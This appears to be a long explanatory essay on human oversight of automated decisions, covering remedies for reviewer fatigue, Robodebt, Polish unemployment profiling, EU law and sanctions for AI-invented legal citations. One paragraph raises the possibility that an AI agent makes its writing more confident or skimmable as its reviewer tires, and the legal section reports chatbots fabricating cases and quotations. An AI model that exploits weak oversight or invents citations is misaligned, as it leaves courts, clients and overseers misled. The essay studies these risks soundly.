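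The planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate how realistic planted images looked, because visible editing artefacts and implausible scenes might make the technique less effective. Screeners judged a sizeable minority unrealistic. A reviewer who learns to recognise unrealistic planted errors will score well without getting better at catching real ones. An insurer would also need to withdraw each planted error before anyone paid the claim, as the airport's system removes the planted image.

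Airports also limit how long screeners work. In the European Union, a screener may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. The limit may be sensible, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, so the rule's existence is not evidence that it works.

### An inventory of remedies

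In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collected these and other remedies for people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers and deployers should give those abilities the same priority as the agents' abilities. They sort the remedies into six groups but do not grade them by evidence. In the table, "tested" means only that someone has tried the measure or a similar one on people, often with older automation.

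| Group | Tested | Proposed for overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, or having to ask for it: mixed results | Questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind |
| Choosing what needs sign-off | Sorting mammograms by risk, as in MASAI: good results | Limits on what an agent may do without approval; reviewing related actions together; automatic checks where no judgement is needed |
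| Monitoring reviewers | Planted errors: useful for measurement, unproven as a way to improve detection | Tracking review times, overrides and requests for more evidence |
| Training | Teaching people how automation errs: partly helpful for Skitka's students, not enough to protect the doctors in Qazi's trial | Regular work without AI; learning to notice one's own failing attention |
| Workload | Time limits: in use at airports, with little known about their effect | Rotation between assisted and unassisted work; sharing long tasks between people |
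| Role design | Telling pilots that they were accountable: no significant difference | Expert reviewers who gain nothing from approving and have no targets for volume |

Mitchell and colleagues say that two of the monitoring ideas are their own, and describe no tests of them. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

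They expect no single remedy to be enough and recommend using several together. Their best argument is that some remedies depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time and others do not. A tired clerk can answer thoughtlessly when asked what would change her mind, but a compulsory break or a planted error still works when she is tired. This favours the remedies in the lower half of the table, which have the least evidence behind them and leave most of the work to the deployer.

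Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer can use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. EU rules already require extra training for airport screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. A clerk who expects the same treatment has good reason to resist monitoring, especially if her score rests on too few planted errors to be reliable.

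Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for it. If an insurer tracks how long the clerk spends on each claim, she can leave claims open while she does something else. If the insurer tracks how often she overrules the AI, she can overturn a few answers at random, which can easily add more errors than her review removes.

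Planted errors are harder to game if they resemble real ones, because the surest way to catch them is to read the claim. They are also easier to interpret, since a falling override rate could mean that the clerk has stopped thinking or that the model has improved, whereas a missed planted error shows that the clerk accepted a known mistake. An insurer that wanted the benefit with less surveillance could report results by team and use them only to decide when people need breaks, practice or fewer claims. It could then no longer identify weak individuals, but its ability to do so is limited at these sample sizes anyway.

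### Whether a reviewer should be there at all

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a reviewer improves the result. The best-known evidence against it is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The effect was small, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

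The average combined two opposite results. Adding the AI brought gains when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people brought losses when the AI alone was better. Approving claims involves making a decision, and teams also had losses on tasks of that kind. They did better on tasks that involved creating something.

The experiments in that analysis predate current models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* found a single randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. Doctors did no better with the model's help, although the model alone scored higher, and the trial did not establish why. Medical Economics reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. These cases are much harder than a doctor's usual work, so the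 gap in an ordinary clinic could be very different. Still, a doctor who correctly diagnoses about one hard case in six is unlikely to improve a system's answers by checking them from memory.

Complementarity requires a human-AI pair to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. The heart-sound trial failed this test in all four blocks. Participants did worse than the AI when it worked and worse than unaided doctors when it did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest a more lenient standard, under which oversight succeeds if the pair either beats the AI or does at least as well as people unaided. Beating the AI is too lenient a test when the system is broken, since a doctor could have passed it in the last block by getting one recording right.

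That block also shows the best reason for keeping a reviewer. The AI alone would have got every recording wrong, and participants got 58% right. Suppose that a hospital's AI has broken down completely for a share q of its cases and otherwise works as it did in the first block. The share of correct answers is then

AI alone: 0.90(1 − q)

AI with review: 0.81(1 − q) + 0.58q.

Review gives the better total only if q is more than about 13%. A hospital would presumably notice a complete breakdown long before it affected one case in eight, and milder faults would give reviewers less to correct. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious. If reviewers prevented a few disasters but introduced many small mistakes, review could be worthwhile at a much lower q.

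Instead of having doctors review every case, the hospital could let the AI's answers stand in routine cases and have doctors read a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would reveal a malfunction, and the doctors would keep practising. This would not protect patients outside the sample, so it suits decisions that someone can correct later. The hospital would also need to have measured the AI alone, its doctors alone and the two together on the same cases, because it cannot otherwise know whether review is helping.

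Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned models could make human oversight obsolete only through advances nobody has demonstrated, and that agents used by people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. The second point is persuasive, but it shows only that someone should be able to detect and correct failures, not that a person should approve each action. Deployers are not always free to choose whether to have oversight, though. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that would score better without it.

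## Human oversight of automated benefit and credit decisions

Laws that require human oversight mostly concern decisions that a government or company makes about one person, such as whether she keeps a benefit or gets a loan. In Australia, the government removed officials from such decisions and raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. In Poland, officials formally made the decisions but almost always accepted what the computer proposed. European law aims to prevent both outcomes by limiting the decisions a computer may make alone and, soon, by specifying what an overseer needs.

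### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department designed it to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Recipients' benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed only their total earnings for a longer period, often a year. The department divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as their actual fortnightly earnings.

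Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and that a recipient loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. A student works full time for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing, says so, and correctly receives $500 each time. Averaging changes her record:

average earnings = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

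benefit at that income = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75

false debt = 13 × ($500 − $75) = $5,525.

A researcher who analysed income averaging for the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Earnings are unlikely to be that stable for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

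Before Robodebt, an official who saw a mismatch with the tax records normally investigated it before raising a debt, for instance by getting payslips from the recipient or her employer. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the recipient and left her to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If she did not reply or could not find them, the system used the average. The officials had mattered because they obtained information the computer lacked. An official who approved the averages without seeing payslips would have approved the student's false debt too.

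The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reported. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government took almost three more years to say it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

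Some reviewers had caught the error long before. The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each one settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep averaging other people's income.

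Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had been told in an early briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal said it would not. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also criticised senior officials and, in a sealed chapter, named people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. Blame reached more senior people than it had in the Uber case, perhaps partly because Robodebt had left no junior operator to blame.

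### A power that Polish officials rarely used

Poland introduced a computerised questionnaire in its job centres in 2014 to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, eight of the 24 answers came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. A formula turned the answers into a score, which placed each person in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third profile, who made up about a third of the unemployed, could get almost none.

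The counsellor had the final say and could change the profile the computer chose. According to ministry figures, counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once. Later research still put the rate below 4%.

A counsellor could accept the computer's profile without explaining why, but to change it she had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A highlighted message reminded her that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had very little time to find a reason for a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and by December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

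The low override rate could mean that the formula was usually right, though in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate also limits how many errors counsellors could have corrected. If the formula put 5% of people in the wrong profile, and every change in the ministry's figures was correct, counsellors fixed at most 0.58/5, or about 12%, of its errors.

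Counsellors did influence results in ways that the override rate does not count. The questionnaire asked why a person found it hard to take up work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people who seemed to lack only an address. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) attribute the reluctance to override partly to such workarounds, along with policy and the way offices were run. These workarounds involved judgement, but nobody could review it. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the answer options from the people they interviewed, who had no right of appeal against the profile.

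Counsellors could not have fixed the scheme's larger faults by changing individual profiles. The ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, regardless of their needs, and it kept the scoring secret until a court ordered disclosure. The state auditor found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data used for profiling, and the government abolished profiling the next year.

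### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

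An organisation might try to avoid these duties by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and sells them to lenders. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

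The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. In that situation, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank probably could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

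The ruling does not ban credit scores. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. The Court also did not define "strongly". A bank might follow the score in 98% of cases because its staff never look at anything else, or because they assess each application properly and the score is reliable. To tell these apart, the bank could have staff decide some applications before seeing the score, as half the participants did in the heart-sound trial.

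### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The GDPR determines when a person must be involved. The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what that person needs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The insurance clerk's claims assistant is probably not on the list, because it summarises claims for damage and does not price life or health cover.

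Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the Act's name for the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before selling it, the provider must build in oversight measures where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

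- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act normally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for benefit or credit decisions.

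Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and report the risk. Companies that breach either article risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a welfare agency may face lower fines than a bank.

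These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission justified the delay partly by saying that technical standards, including one on human oversight, were late. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to give an overseer competence, training and authority, or how to enforce the duty. The fines address part of her complaint, but the text does leave the deployer to work out what is "necessary".

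The Polish job centres show why that matters, because counsellors had the authority to change a profile but little time or encouragement to use it. Neither article mentions caseloads or what happens to an overseer who is wrong. "Necessary support" could cover both, if a regulator or court reads it that way. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, was more explicit in a 2025 paper on automated decisions. According to Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary, it advised that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

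Support also includes telling overseers how to do the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants asked to be told clearly what they were responsible for and where the AI tended to fail. The researchers studied what overseers want but did not measure whether providing it helps them catch more errors.

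The Act might not have applied to Robodebt or the Polish system. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's earnings by 26 is such a rule, and so is a fixed table of points for answers to a questionnaire. The GDPR has no such limit, so Article 22 can still apply to these systems.

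### Green's case against oversight rules

Oversight rules can do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A rubber stamp technically satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. People with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defined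 "meaningful" oversight precisely enough for anyone to check compliance.

Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security. An agency can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion. The developer of one widely used score acknowledged that the score was sometimes wrong and said that staff should override it where appropriate.

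The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed the rubber-stamp loophole, and the final AI Act is more specific than most of the rules Green surveyed. But his central objection still applies. Although Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, neither it nor Article 26 sets a share of errors that overseers must catch or requires deployers to measure that share. An agency could train its staff, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias, and still not know whether they improve its decisions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) therefore argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works.

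Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with a human overseer. The agency would then have to publish its justification, and could use the system only after public review and approval. The AI Act requires only a small part of this. Public bodies and lenders must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and describe their oversight arrangements, but they do not have to prove that those arrangements work or get public approval.

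### An experiment with a biased adviser

Human oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional made 12 choices, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

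A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had a "generic" system that used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told those with AI advice which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

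The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants could overrule it to follow their own preferences, and 60% had said beforehand that they preferred German applicants. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

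In a conference summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, compared with about half if they had chosen between the two applicants at random. So participants often rejected the advice, but not in a way that removed its bias. An employer that counted overrides would have seen frequent signs of independent judgement and missed the bias. In the Polish case, by contrast, overrides were rare, and staff exercised some of their judgement through the answers they ticked.

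The pay scheme limits what the experiment can show. Participants earned more by picking applicants who performed well, and lost nothing by discriminating. The generic system was also more accurate on the researchers' data (about 91% for hiring, compared with about 85% for the fair system), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Loan officers with targets to meet face similar incentives, but the experiment is a poor test of someone whose only job is to catch discrimination and whose pay does not depend on the loan. The EU Policy Lab (2025) said in its summary that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this conclusion for overseers who share their employer's incentives, and most overseers will.

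### The case for individual review

Defenders of individual review can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to look at each case. Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. An algorithm assesses people using the factors its designers chose, but a case may depend on others. The Polish questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so only a person could take it into account. Some counsellors did not always use that knowledge to the homeless person's benefit, which is a reason to let people see and appeal such decisions.

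There is also evidence that experienced staff can catch an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls about possible child neglect and abuse, and staff decide which families to investigate. A technical fault gave some calls the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones and overrode many of the mistakes, a result that Green acknowledges. The staff could look up other information about the family. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only six characteristics, all of which the generic system had already used, so like any reviewer without extra information, they had little to add except their own preferences.

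This suggests a narrower job for the reviewer than most oversight rules give her. She should look for facts that the system does not have, and the agency should give her the time and records to find them. Like the insurance clerk, she is unlikely to notice from single cases that a formula is biased. Australia's tribunal members did recognise that averaging was wrong, but they could only cancel the debts in the cases they heard. Rules could require an agency to pause a system once a set number of appeals had succeeded on the same ground, which would connect individual review to the kind of institutional oversight Green wants.

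Green's proposal requires proof from the algorithm but not from the officials it would replace, so it could preserve a worse process. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. Political approval doesn't guarantee a sound system either, since Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt and Poland's parliament passed the law behind profiling. But Cabinet was misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation, and the Polish ministry kept its formula secret. Green's rules would have required both governments to publish how their systems worked before using them, and a student with a few payslips could then have pointed out the error in dividing annual income by 26.

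## Lawyers' responsibility for citations invented by AI

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it, regardless of who or what wrote it. In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, which long predates language models. Lawyers have nevertheless kept filing documents containing court cases and quotations made up by AI systems, usually called "hallucinations".

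### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely publicised case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it in March 2023. According to Judge Castel's sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca had read the filing only for style. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and looked up none of the cases.

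Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of the cases, but LoDuca and his colleague did not withdraw the filing. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, he got extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. The two men began to admit the truth only in late May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 in total and to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel added that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth early.

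### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when Simon Willison (2025) wrote about it, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It grew by about five cases a day over those last five months.

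Most of the people caught in the United States had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools. *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, by the barrister Matthew Lee, found a similar pattern in Britain, where 21 of the 38 decisions he had traced involved people without a lawyer and 10 involved lawyers.

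US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. That does not mean lawyers became more careless, because

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

The number of cases in the database depends on how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file, what share of them contain invented material, and how often courts notice. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings, and fakes that nobody notices are never recorded. Recorded cases rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If lawyers had filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents, and courts had become twice as likely to notice a fake, the share with invented material would have fallen by about a quarter. Those two multipliers are hypothetical, but nothing in the database rules them out. For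 the same reason, the database can't be used to tell whether sanctions have made lawyers check more carefully.

### The duties of managers in Ayinde

In June 2025 the English High Court ruled on two such cases together, one involving a trainee barrister and the other an experienced solicitor's firm with a very large claim. In her judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) also considered who else should have prevented the use of invented citations.

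The trainee, Sarah Forey, had cited five cases that did not exist in a claim for temporary housing. When the council's solicitor asked about them, the law centre that had hired her sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Forey denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and was lying about it.

In the other case, a solicitor submitted material for an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. His client had found the citations, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked them. One was to a decision attributed to the judge who was handling the application.

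The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. A lawyer who relies on someone else's research has the same duty. Professional bodies had been warning about AI since 2023, but the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They told managing partners, regulators and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers understand and meet their duties, and said that the court would ask in future hearings whether these leaders had done so.

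The court also considered what each person could have done. It found no fault with the paralegal who had sent the "cosmetic errors" email, because she had referred everything to her supervisor and followed his instructions. It referred the supervisor to his regulator, partly to establish whether he had made sure that Forey was competent for the work. It asked Forey's regulator to examine how her chambers had supervised her, which was in dispute. The judges decided against contempt proceedings partly because a case against Forey alone could not deal with the people who had trained her and given her the work. The judges thus took some care not to make the most junior lawyer a moral crumple zone, although Forey still faced an investigation and had already been ordered to pay £2,000.

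### Two failed checks at a large firm

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, had many of the measures that the English judges wanted. It let lawyers use AI tools only after they completed two training modules, and it tracked completion. It also instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". On 9 April 2026 the firm still filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy case that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

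Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, explained in a letter to the judge how citations invented by AI ended up in a motion. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's separate review of citations then missed the invented ones, along with other mistakes that people had apparently made. The motion and related filings needed about 40 corrections.

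The failed review is more worrying than the broken rule, because somebody in a firm of that size will eventually break a rule, and the review was supposed to catch the result. A firm that tracks who has completed the training knows that its lawyers have heard the rule, but not whether its reviewers would notice a fake case. It could find out by planting a few fake cases in drafts, as long as it removed them before filing. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans.

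### Judges who signed AI drafts

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named the wrong parties and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced it after the state's lawyers objected. That October he told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the original order, and called the posting of the draft "a lapse in human oversight". A second federal judge made a similar admission about an unrelated case. Both said the orders had gone out without their chambers' usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026).

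Judge Wingate said he had taken steps to prevent a repeat, but Stieber (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* that his replacement order also cited a nonexistent ruling. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a later injunction he had issued in the case and reassigned the case to another judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Wingate had said the errors were "clerical" and did not affect the legal reasoning, but the appeals court held that an objective observer might question the proceedings' impartiality.

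Both judges already had a review procedure, but their staff bypassed it. A stricter review would therefore help only if nobody could issue an order without completing it.

### Why personal liability has not ended the problem

Checking takes time, and the usual penalty is small. Vaquill found a payment recorded in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was over $110,000. If, for example, checking a brief takes three hours and skipping the check carries a 2% chance of a $3,000 payment, the expected cost of skipping it is $60, or $20 for each hour saved. Lawyers also risk their reputation and sometimes their licence, but a lawyer with a deadline that evening may not think about either.

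Courts also tend to impose lighter sanctions on lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to be honest once somebody has found the error, but it also weakens their incentive to check citations in the first place.

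Liability deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge told another lawyer that not knowing the risk was by then a poor excuse. The lawyer's clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge then found seven more that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer knew that Claude had invented quotations, and his mistake was to use it to check its own work.

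The fakes are also hard to spot by eye. Charlotin told the AFP news agency that legal citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a model to imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. One of Forey's five cases had a real reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. A reviewer who looks up dozens of citations and finds that nearly all are real may also develop approval fatigue.

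Finally, lawyers rely on one another. LoDuca assumed that Schwartz had done the research properly. The law centre in Ayinde never checked the cases its barristers cited, because it hired them for their expertise. Partners in large firms have juniors to check citations, and would lose the benefit of delegating if they repeated all of that work. A Delaware judge made some allowance for this, finding three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fining only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

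### Better lawyers or better tools

Gareth Davies, a lawyer who manages legal risk for an Australian air traffic programme, argues in *The AI Alignment Trap* (2026) that the remedy lies with the user. Nobody tries to align a law library, he writes, because the profession trains lawyers to use one and blames them if they copy a precedent they do not understand. He thinks making AI systems safer can even do harm, because people stop scrutinising output presented as validated. He still wants developers to help users exercise their own judgement, by building tools that reveal uncertainty and raise counter-arguments.

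Davies considers the objection that tools need guardrails because most people will never develop such habits. He answers that guardrails contribute to the carelessness they are meant to contain. That may be true over decades, but it does not help a tenant who has to file a document next week without a lawyer. People without lawyers account for most of the US cases.

This particular error also has a simpler remedy. A computer can search a reliable database for every case cited in a brief, and checking that a case exists takes no legal judgement. Charlotin has built one such checker. A checker has to compare the name of the case with the reference number, or a citation like Forey's, with a number borrowed from another case, would pass. Courts could also run the check when they receive a filing, which would cover people without lawyers. It would work best if a failed search stopped the filing,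 because people can ignore the result, as Schwartz did when he searched for one of his cases, failed to find it, and kept quiet.

Whoever checks a citation has to look it up in a database of real judgments, because another language model may repeat the mistake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Those tools may have improved, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used one sold by Westlaw, a leading legal publisher.

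A lawyer has to check more than whether a cited source exists. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from these cases, and Legal Reader reported the results in *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts Can Standardize a Response* (2026).

| Error | Share | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Searching for the citation |
| The case exists, but the quotation is not in it | 20% | Searching the text of the judgment |
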